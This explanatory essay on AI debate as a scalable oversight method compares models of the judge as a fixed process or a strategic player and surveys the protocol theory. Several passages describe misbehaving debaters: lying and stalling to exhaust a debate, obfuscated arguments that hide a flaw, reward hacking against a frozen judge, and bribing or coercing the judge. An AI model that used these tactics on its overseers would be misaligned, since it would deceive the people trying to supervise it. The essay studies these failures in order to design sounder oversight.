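# The judge in AI oversight games: fixed random process or strategic player

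## Debate, its judge, and how games are drawn

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to check directly. Two systems argue over the answer before a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, and the judge's verdict decides which system gets the reward. Proponents hope that training on these verdicts teaches the systems to argue for what is true. Testing this mathematically requires a formal description of the judge, and the literature contains more than one.

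In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides on a claim about a little-known technology. In one case they disputed whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or had dealt only with exploratory research. Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words. A participant without expertise in the field said which side seemed right, read the exchange, and then chose again. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% after.

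A mathematical model can treat the judge as part of the environment, a fixed process that turns each transcript into a verdict with certain probabilities. It can also treat the judge as a player who wants to be right, knows that both systems want to win, and discounts their arguments accordingly. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they differ when the systems change how they argue. A player who expects the change will read the arguments differently, while a fixed process will give any transcript the same chance of each verdict as before.

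### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. A human judge would work from plain instructions, for example that the winner is the agent "who said the most useful true thing". After training, the developers can skip the argument and take the answer.

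"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after two statements would have chosen Bali without remembering the passport. Stopping after three would have led the judge to choose Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments instead of listing every consideration about beaches and temperatures. An agent loses if it abandons its line, for example if Alice suddenly proposes Hawaii.

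The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question for each setting. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training must also find such an equilibrium and stay near it, which is a separate problem. The claim depends on the judge as much as on the debaters, since a refutation only helps if the judge recognises it. Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a falsehood that the judge believes from the start may survive any rebuttal.

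"Debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a problem and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these from judge-mediated debate. A simple vote has no separate judge to model.

### Training one system against a judge

The usual alternative to debate is single-agent reward modelling, which has no opponent. Developers train one system to produce answers that score well with a judge, or with a second model trained to predict the judge's scores. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people provide the scores, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does. Score predictors save human time, and Irving and colleagues suggest using them in debate too, so that people need to judge only a fraction of the exchanges.

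*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares single-agent training with debate, using the same judge for both. In the single-agent version, Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the judge, a smaller model, votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Her reward r is the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob, who is the same model as Alice in a different role, writes a critique before the vote and receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. (The rewards add up to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the equilibria.) The judge's weights stay frozen throughout. Both versions risk reward hacking, where the system in training learns to exploit systematic errors in the judge.

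Carro and colleagues used consultancy, a one-sided conversation, to imitate the RLHF signal. A single copy of the model argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could ask it questions. Human accuracy was 51.25% before the consultancy and 48.75% after. They did not train any system on the verdicts from the debates or the consultancies, so the results show how well people judge but not what training against those people would produce.

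Irving and colleagues compare the methods more abstractly by replacing the human with an algorithm H, which returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject. A lone system facing question q looks for some x that the judge accepts:

∃x: H(q, x) = 1

In a debate of two statements, Alice has to find an x that the judge still accepts after any reply y from Bob:

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further statement adds another alternation. With a polynomial number of statements, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A lone system with the same kind of judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

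In these formulas, the verdict depends on the debaters' statements x and y, but H is the same function whether Alice is habitually honest or habitually deceptive. A judge who grew suspicious of a style of argument because liars had adopted it would need a different H.

### Players, equilibria and commitment

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player that depends on everybody's strategies. A strategy is a complete plan: it specifies what the player does in every situation that could come up, and it may include randomising. Write σⁱ for player i's strategy and σ⁻ⁱ for everyone else's. A Nash equilibrium is then a profile σ̂ in which, for every player i,

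σ̂ⁱ ∈ arg max uⁱ(σⁱ, σ̂⁻ⁱ)

so that each player's strategy is a best response to the others.

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) illustrates this with a game of deterrence. One side threatens to retaliate if attacked, and either means it or is bluffing. The adversary either attacks or holds back. Each cell lists the deterring side's payoff first.

| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
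|---|---|---|
| Threat is real | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Threat is a bluff | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, the game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. Either the threat is real and the adversary holds back, or the threat is a bluff and the adversary attacks. The players cannot work out from the theory alone which one to expect.

The outcome changes if the deterring side can bind itself to retaliate and let the adversary see that it has done so. The adversary then compares −1000 with −1 and holds back, and the deterring side collects 1. The binding matters because, after an actual attack, a side that could still choose would prefer −1 to −1000 and would not retaliate. Vonk and colleagues call a threat non-credible when a rational player would have no incentive to carry it out later. Game theorists call a game in which one player commits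 to a strategy and the other responds a Stackelberg game. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), for instance, one agent commits to a policy at the start of each episode and its partner responds with its own.

The deterrence game is not zero-sum, and its two equilibria give the deterring side very different payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, all Nash equilibria give the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses this fact to analyse debate. Two debaters in front of a fixed judge are playing a two-player zero-sum game. A judge with goals is a third player, whose payoff need not mirror anyone else's, so the guarantee of a single value no longer applies to the game as a whole.

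### Chance, decision and utility nodes

An influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. Circles or ovals stand for chance variables, which *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) describes as variables whose values nature chooses. Squares stand for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow into a chance or utility node means its value depends on the node at the other end. An arrow into a decision node means the decision-maker can see the node at the other end before choosing. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the diagrams to several players by assigning each square and diamond to one of them.

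Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) define these diagrams formally in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. Every chance variable V comes with a probability distribution Pr(V | parents of V), where the parents are the nodes with arrows into V. For a decision variable D, the player who owns it chooses the distribution, called a decision rule π(D | parents of D), to raise the expected sum of that player's utilities. Once every player has chosen their rules, the diagram is an ordinary probability model, and the probability of any outcome is the product of the Pr and π terms.

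The first example has five nodes. The chance node T determines whether a worker is hard-working or lazy. The worker knows T and decides whether to go to university (the square D¹). The firm sees whether the worker has a degree and decides whether to offer a job (the square D²). There is no arrow from T to D² because the firm cannot observe the worker's temperament. Two diamonds represent the worker's and the firm's payoffs. The worker gains 5 from getting a job and loses 1 from going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard one.

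Hammond and colleagues draw the firm's automated hiring system as a decision. It could equally be treated as a program with a set rule and drawn as a circle, as a chance node. As in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014), a chance node with the same possible values and incoming arrows replaces the decision node. This can change the outcome a good deal. Suppose that one worker in five is hard-working.

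In the first case, the circle, a program offers a job to every graduate and to nobody else. Everyone is then better off going to university, since a hard worker ends up with 4 and a lazy one with 3, compared with 0 if they don't go. All workers get a degree and the firm hires them all, so its average payoff is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1 per applicant.

If the firm is drawn as a square, making it a player, the outcome under the program is not an equilibrium. When everyone has a degree, the firm does better by rejecting everyone, since its average loss is then only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. In one equilibrium of this game, nobody studies and the firm hires nobody. In another, all the hard workers and half of the lazy ones study, and the firm makes offers to 40% of graduates at random. The firm's average payoff is −0.2 in both.

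If the firm publicly commits to hiring 39% of graduates, picked at random, and nobody else, a lazy worker would expect 0.39 × 5 − 2 = −0.05 from university and stays away, while a hard worker expects 0.95 and goes. The firm averages 0.2 × (0.39 × 3 − 0.61 × 1), or about 0.11, and comes out ahead for the first time. But because every graduate is now a hard worker, the firm is tempted to hire them all, and if workers foresaw that, the lazy ones would enrol too.

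The three cases had the same arrows and payoffs and differed only in where the firm's rule came from. A judge is in a similar position to the firm, inferring the truth from arguments as the firm infers temperament from degrees. Unlike degrees, though, arguments may be no harder for a liar to produce than for an honest debater. Hammond and colleagues also describe a test, strategic relevance, for whether one player's rule can affect another's best choice, but it assumes that someone has already decided which nodes are squares.

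### The human drawn both ways

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the main proposals for safe advanced AI in this notation, so readers can compare how each one treats the human. Its diagram of debate has a question Q, a series of statements by the two systems, a judgment J by the user, and a reward for each system that depends on J. One system's decisions and utilities are red and the other's are green. J has no owner and is drawn as an ordinary random variable between the statements and the rewards.

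They treat reward modelling the same way. Write S for the state of the world, A for the system's action and Θᴴ for the human's preferences, which the system cannot see. The feedback at step i is

Dᵢ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sᵢ, Aᵢ; Θᴴ)

where G is "some data-generation process". A reward model M, trained on the feedback so far, then produces the reward Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁). The human's preferences do enter this model, but as a parameter of G. Nobody in the diagram chooses feedback in order to satisfy them.

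In the same set of diagrams, the human is a player under cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is for. The human's actions are drawn as decision nodes with their own colour. Everitt and colleagues remark that CIRL and reward modelling look much alike if the human's actions are read as the feedback data. Some arrows differ because in CIRL the human's actions change the world and the robot observes them, whereas in reward modelling the feedback acts on the reward.

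Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the change because a human modelled as part of the environment, as in Fern and colleagues' 2014 work, has no incentive to teach. An example about office supplies shows why this is a problem. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

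Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who picks the best immediate option makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this behaviour, and initially considered every θ equally likely, concludes that θ is above 0.5, on average 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on their own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's. A fixed process would never make that trade, because its choices don't depend on how the robot will respond. The counterpart in debate would be a judge who picks verdicts partly to teach the debaters.

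*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) puts the boundary in the same place. If the human behaves independently of the robot, the robot has a one-agent planning problem; otherwise, the problem is a game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce their game to a one-agent problem by imagining a coordinator who plans for both sides, which works because the human and robot share a single payoff. Debaters have opposed payoffs, so this method doesn't work for a debate with a strategic judge.

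The most explicit statement about the judge's status in debate is a footnote in Kovařík and Carey. They think it useful to see the judge as a parameter of the game rather than a player. The parameter determines which answers and arguments are legal, when the debate ends, which check the judge runs at the end, and how the debaters' payoffs follow from these, but not the world or the debaters' language. If the judge also asks questions during the debate, they would add a "chance" player with a fixed strategy. They say they do not analyse the human judge's role in detail. They also warn that debaters might bribe or coerce the judge, and that the judge would only have to believe the offer or threat for this to work. This concern fits poorly with treating the judge as a parameter, because a fixed rule can include giving in to bribes, but explaining why a bribe works requires assuming that the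 judge wants something.

Most later theory has kept the judge fixed. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) the game has two players, with human judgment behind the payoffs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes its human verifier by bounds on two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, represent human judgment as an oracle that takes a question and returns 0 or 1, and they write that all earlier theoretical work on debate had also modelled it as a black box. That is a fair description of the research that grew out of complexity theory, but it is too sweeping for theory in general. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, measure the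 risk of competitive debate as

min over J of max over e ∈ E(J) of P(J(X₀, Mₑ) ≠ Y)

Here J is the judge's rule, E(J) is the set of Nash equilibria between the debaters under that rule, X₀ is what the judge knows beforehand, Mₑ is the resulting transcript and Y is the right answer. Someone in this model picks J to keep errors low, assuming the debaters will settle on the equilibrium worst for the judge.

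Experimenters have a practical reason to keep the judge fixed. In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from six random pixels, which it did 59.4% of the time, and then froze it. Two agents who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name at the start. With pixels chosen this way, the classifier favoured the true digit on 88.9% of images. The researchers explain that training the judge together with the agents would have undermined the test, because it requires knowing the right answers during the game, and debate is meant for cases where nobody knows them.

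None of this makes the fixed judge correct as a description of people. Everitt and colleagues take a pragmatic line on what to treat as an agent: it is worth doing when it predicts behaviour well. They also admit that the agent view tends to hide bounded rationality and vulnerability to adversarial inputs, and both are serious concerns with human judges. Four models of the judge cover the options:

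- A **fixed judge** is a chance node, whose rule, errors included, stays the same when the debaters' strategies change.
- A **strategic judge** is a decision node, a player who best-responds to the debaters' strategies.
- A **committed judge** follows a rule that someone chose in advance, announced and then kept.
- An **adaptive judge** follows a rule that someone revises or retrains as the debaters change.

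The frozen model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is a fixed judge. They mention the alternative of updating it on new data during training, which would have made it an adaptive judge. Chen and colleagues' formula describes a committed judge, because the rule comes first and the debaters respond to it. Debaters can't distinguish a committed judge from a fixed judge with the same rule, so the best way to argue is the same against either.

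## Debate with a fixed judge

Two debaters in front of a fixed judge play a zero-sum game, so all their Nash equilibria have the same value. The proof is short. Let u(A, B) be the first debater's expected payoff, and suppose that (A, B) and (A′, B′) are both equilibria. Then

u(A, B) ≥ u(A′, B) ≥ u(A′, B′)

The first step holds because A is a best response to B. The second holds because B′ minimizes the first debater's payoff against A′. Swapping the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so the payoffs are equal. A and B′ also form an equilibrium, so the debaters, unlike the two sides in the deterrence game, don't have to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind.

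Opposed payoffs also discourage collusion. Kovařík and Carey point out that if both debaters were rewarded whenever both answers looked good, each could gain by keeping quiet about the other's mistakes.

The zero-sum structure makes the outcome of a debate predictable, but the judge's rule determines whether that outcome is a true answer. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and each debater picks one. If they differ, the judge chooses the true answer with probability p, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If they agree, each gets ½. Whatever the other debater does, telling the truth is better when p = 0.6 and lying is better when p = 0.4. Each debater's equilibrium payoff is ½ in both cases.

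### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey use a deliberately simple game called feature debate to study which questions a fixed judge gets right. The game is modelled on the experiment in which two agents revealed pixels to a classifier. The world is a list of features w₁, w₂, …, each between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know the whole list. They state their answers, a₁ and a₂, and then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters don't lie about features, because the opponent would point out a lie and the judge can check one feature per debate.

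The judge knows how likely each possible world was at the outset. After the last argument, the judge's belief is the average of f over the worlds that fit what the debaters have revealed:

f̂ = E[f(W) | revealed features]

Debater 1 receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and debater 2 receives the negative of that, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief gets the higher payoff. The judge's belief changes during a debate, but the judge is still fixed because the same revealed features always lead to the same belief.

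Whoever gave the higher answer wants to push f̂ up, and the opponent wants to push it down. Let L be the final belief under optimal play when the upward debater speaks first, and H the final belief when the downward debater does:

L = max min … max min f̂

H = min max … min max f̂

Each maximum or minimum is over the next feature to reveal. L is never above H, because speaking second is never a disadvantage. A coin toss decides who goes first, so the final belief is L half the time and H the other half. Averaging the two cases gives debater 1 an expected payoff of

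dist(a₂, [L, H]) − dist(a₁, [L, H])

where dist is how far an answer lies outside the interval, and is zero inside it. (Kovařík and Carey's proof has an extra factor of one half here, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Debaters control only their own distance, so the optimal answers are exactly those from L to H. If L is 0.3 and H is 0.5, an answer of 0.4 costs nothing, while an answer of 0.9 costs 0.4. That remains so if the truth is 0.9.

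Whether debate finds the truth therefore depends on where this interval lies. If f depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them without help. L and H then both equal f(w), and the truth is the only optimal answer. If f depends on even one more feature, this is no longer guaranteed, and Kovařík and Carey show that the error can be as large as possible.

### When time runs out

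In Kovařík and Carey's example, f is 1 if N + 1 particular features all equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Take N = 2, so that three features matter, and suppose all three are 1. The right answer is then 1. The debater arguing for it reveals two of the three, and the opponent uses both turns to reveal irrelevant features, so the judge must guess the third. If features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's belief ends at ½. The debaters' optimal answer is therefore also ½, which gives an error of ½. If only one feature in ten is a 1, the answer is 0.1 and the error is 0.9. To get an error of exactly 1, they let features take any value between 0 and 1 with uniform probability. The judge then gives an unseen feature zero probability of being exactly 1, so the belief stays at 0.

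These are errors in the worst possible world, which may be rare. If the three features are fair coin flips, all of them equal 1 in one world out of eight. In the other seven, the opponent can reveal a 0 and the judge gets the right answer, so the average error is 1/16. Even with a well-calibrated judge, a true claim that needs every part confirmed does badly against an opponent who only has to withhold help.

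Exclusive-or questions are worse on average. Let f be 1 if an odd number of the N + 1 relevant features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. If the features are fair coin flips, the judge's belief stays at ½ even after learning all but one of them, so both debaters do best to answer ½. The truth is always 0 or 1, so the error is ½ in every world.

If 1s are rare, the judge is confident about the same question but keeps changing sides. Suppose six features matter, each has a 1% chance of being 1, and all six are actually 1. Before the debate, the judge gives an odd total a 6% chance. The first revealed feature raises this to 95%, the second lowers it to 4% and the third raises it to 97%, because each time the judge expects the remaining features to be 0.

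A debater who is losing on the merits can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct a question in which one feature represents an unlikely problem and another represents an equally unlikely fix. Neither affects the judge's initial belief. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. For example, one debater might say that a batch of medicine was contaminated, and the other would have to add that the factory destroyed it. With enough such pairs, the dishonest debater can use up the whole debate. In a harsher version, explaining away a problem takes k separate facts, so the honest debater needs k turns to answer one turn of stalling.

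Since the debater who speaks last can exploit an unstable belief, Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the speaking order. If both debaters give optimal answers, the one who argues second gains |a₁ − a₂|, which can be as large as H − L. All answers between L and H are optimal, so at least one optimal answer is wrong by (H − L)/2 or more. A large advantage for the last speaker is therefore a sign that some optimal answers are far from the truth. But optimal answers can also be wrong when the last speaker has no advantage. In the exclusive-or example with fair coins, L and H are both ½, so the order makes no difference, but the error is still ½.

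The order of speaking doesn't matter if the features are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim, because their weights, measured in log odds, add up. Each debater presents the strongest evidence first. A short debate can still leave the judge favouring the wrong side. Suppose there are four items of evidence for a claim, each of weight 1, and two against it, each of weight 1.5, and the judge starts undecided. The full evidence favours the claim by 4 to 3, which gives it a probability of 73%. With two arguments each, the judge hears a total weight of 2 for the claim and 3 against, and ends at 27%. With four each, the judge hears all the evidence and ends at 73%.

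Kovařík and Carey also consider a case where each feature matters less than the one before it, and each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature. If f can vary by at most 1 under their weighting, the error after N rounds is at most 1/2^⌊√N⌋. After sixteen rounds, the error is at most 1/16, although the debaters never reveal any feature completely.

All these results depend on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. Kovařík and Carey compare this with "naive Bayes", a statistical method that treats pieces of evidence as independent. In the three-feature conjunction, the opponent would have revealed a 0 if there had been one, so two turns spent on irrelevant features are strong evidence that the claim is true. The judge ignores this and stays at ½. A judge who allowed for selective evidence would reach the right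 answer, but would no longer be fixed, because its reading of the same features would depend on the debaters' strategies. The result that debates need as many rounds as there are relevant features has therefore been shown only for this kind of judge. It also assumes that the judge starts with accurate probabilities, and Kovařík and Carey leave the effect of a biased prior to future work.

### Human judgment as an oracle

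Feature debate requires a judge with a complete probability model of the world, but protocols based on the theory of interactive proofs require only a person who can answer small yes-or-no questions. These protocols represent human judgment as an oracle O, a function that the debaters and the judge can query but cannot look inside. A verifier, which is a fixed set of rules, decides who has won and queries O when the rules call for it.

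One reason to have two debaters is that human judgment is a black box. In a classical interactive proof, one powerful but untrusted prover convinces a much weaker verifier, and a theorem shows that this works for every problem in PSPACE. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that such proofs require a precise mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgment. When any one of the oracle's answers could change the result, a verifier with a lone prover has to check them all. A second debater removes this burden by pointing to the wrong answer.

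*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) considers tasks with written instructions, some of which call for human judgment. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning among college students. The instructions are to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. O judges whether a flaw is clear. If the whole task takes T steps, a person working alone might have to make about T judgments to check the result.

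In the debate, Alice writes out all T steps and predicts what a human would say wherever the instructions require it. Bob names one step that he considers wrong. The verifier checks only that step, asking a human at most one question, and Alice wins if the step is correct. If her conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the task himself. Alice wins whichever step Bob names if she has done everything correctly. The honest side needs computing time of order T log T, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. The result holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

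The verifier's rules define a game in which Alice's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and Bob's is one minus that. Honest play earns Alice 1 against any Bob if the claim is true, while honest play by Bob holds her to 0 if it is false. The value of the game therefore shows whether the claim is true, whereas in the opening example it was ½ whether the judge rewarded truth or lies. Zero-sum payoffs alone don't produce this difference, which depends on the verifier's rule and Bob's ability to find the error.

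For tasks that need little memory, Alice doesn't have to hand over the whole list of steps. She states what the computation looks like halfway through, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this with the half he chose. After 20 rounds, a task of a million steps is down to a single step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. If a circuit of a million logic gates can solve a problem, the judge has to read no more than about 23 bits.

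### Judges who disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues make O random. Each query goes to a randomly chosen person, who says yes with some probability. This makes O a chance node, because that probability depends only on the question.

When answers are random, small errors in their probabilities can add up over a long task, so the protocol works well only for tasks whose outcome is not too sensitive to these errors. If every probability in O changes by at most some small amount, the chance of a final "yes" must change by less than K times that amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of many people's answers with the exclusive-or of those answers. Suppose 100 people would all answer no, and each now has an independent 1% chance of saying yes by mistake. The expected average rises by only 0.01, but the exclusive-or, which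 was certain to be 0, becomes 1 with probability 43%, so K has to be more than 43 for the exclusive-or.

At each step of the revised protocol, Alice states the probability that the next answer is yes. To draw that answer, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the answer is yes if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. Neither debater can rig the draw as long as the other's number is random. Bob can stop the process at any step and dispute the probability. In the caffeine review, Alice might say there is a 3/4 chance that a human would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

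With this protocol the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeated debates can raise that figure. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² and not with the length of the task, but it can still be large because the constant factor is very large. With K = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute. The constant was chosen to make the proof work, and a version that the researchers checked in the proof language Lean uses different constants.

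The assumption of a fixed judge is more plausible here than in an open-ended debate, because the person sees one narrow question and has little opportunity to react to anyone's tactics. But the protocol can only reproduce the conclusion that exhaustive human checking would have reached. If people consistently misjudge a certain type of step, Alice wins by predicting the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify judges who answer some queries incorrectly as an open problem.

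### Obfuscated arguments

Another drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice must be able to produce a complete argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impractical. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem quickly, while a version that humans can follow would be far too long to write out. The natural remedy is recursion, in which Alice splits her claim into a few large subclaims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, Alice splits that one, and so on until a person can judge what is left.

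This fails if Bob knows that something is wrong but cannot tell where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example that uses prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into q ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor x to identify it. Alice then divides whichever range he picks in the same way.

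Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. If exactly one of the final subclaims is false and Bob chooses at random, he reaches it with probability 1/qᵈ after d rounds. With ten subclaims a round and three rounds, he misses it 999 times in 1,000. In earlier experiments, human debaters produced obfuscated arguments about physics questions. An honest debater may also need a long argument, and a dishonest opponent can always say that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

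In this example, the judge rules correctly on every final subclaim, and a Bob with unlimited computing power would win. But real debaters lack the computing power to use his winning strategy, and the best strategies available to them favour the liar. A model of debate therefore needs realistic limits on the debaters as well as an accurate description of the judge.

The essay considers letting Bob challenge Alice with similar problems to see whether she can really solve that type. Bob would build each problem around a solution he already knew. This works in some cases and fails in others.

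### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward if his estimates in the next round move in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimate.

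Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she does the same with that subclaim, his error in the next round is about 0.01. Because her reward depends on the size of his error, she earns very little from a flaw she cannot find herself.

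However, Bob can also be vague about a good argument. If a true conclusion depends on each of a hundred subclaims, a little doubt about each one is enough to make the conclusion look unlikely. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest Alice only if she has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. When no stable argument exists, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting the claim, so stability is necessary for getting useful answers but not for stopping false ones.

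This definition dates from a July 2026 revision. An earlier version bounded conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the others), which led to an error in its main theorem. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability.

In a debate with d levels, an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion when q is 10, so the protocol is meant for arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

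This result depends on the order in which the debaters choose their strategies. The proof constructs Bob by holding Alice's strategy fixed and correcting his probabilities whenever she could tell them apart from the truth. A different Alice may require a different Bob, so the guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice, a debater rather than the judge, commits first and Bob responds. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided the problem meets the theorem's conditions closely enough. For a 95% success rate with ρ = 4 and three levels, the conditions may fail on no more than about four questions in 100,000. *Avoiding Obfuscation* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has had time to adjust.

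### Catching lies by sampling

Li and colleagues get a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, says which are true, and relies on a rule agreed at the start for combining them. Bob can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or draw one subclaim at random for the next round. A person judges whatever is left at the end.

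In their example, the parties have agreed to accept a claim if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is in fact false, no more than half of the papers can really support it. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, and these lies are all among the two-thirds that she counts as support. Bob picks one of those papers at random. His chance of hitting a lie is at least

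(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

He doesn't need any idea which papers are bad. If he can check each paper he draws, Alice has only about a 1% chance of escaping detection after sixteen independent draws.

Suppose instead that Alice says 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. One lie could change the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out. The protocol doesn't require this, because it treats such a narrow margin as a reason to reject the argument.

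| Alice's argument | Lies needed to overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | Bob's chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers must support the claim, and two-thirds do | One-sixth of all papers | 4 | 25% |
| Most papers must support the claim, and 50 of 99 do | One paper | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 papers must support the claim, and all do | One paper | 99 | about 1% |

The quantity ρ is called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then make the sum of all the weights as small as possible:

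ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of errors that changes the conclusion

Bob draws each subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims are together enough to change it, so their weights tᵢ sum to at least 1 and Bob draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. ρ also measures stability in prover-estimator debate. For the prime-number argument, in which every range has to be free of factors, ρ equals the number of ranges. If the limit on ρ is lower than that number, Alice loses as soon as she makes the argument.

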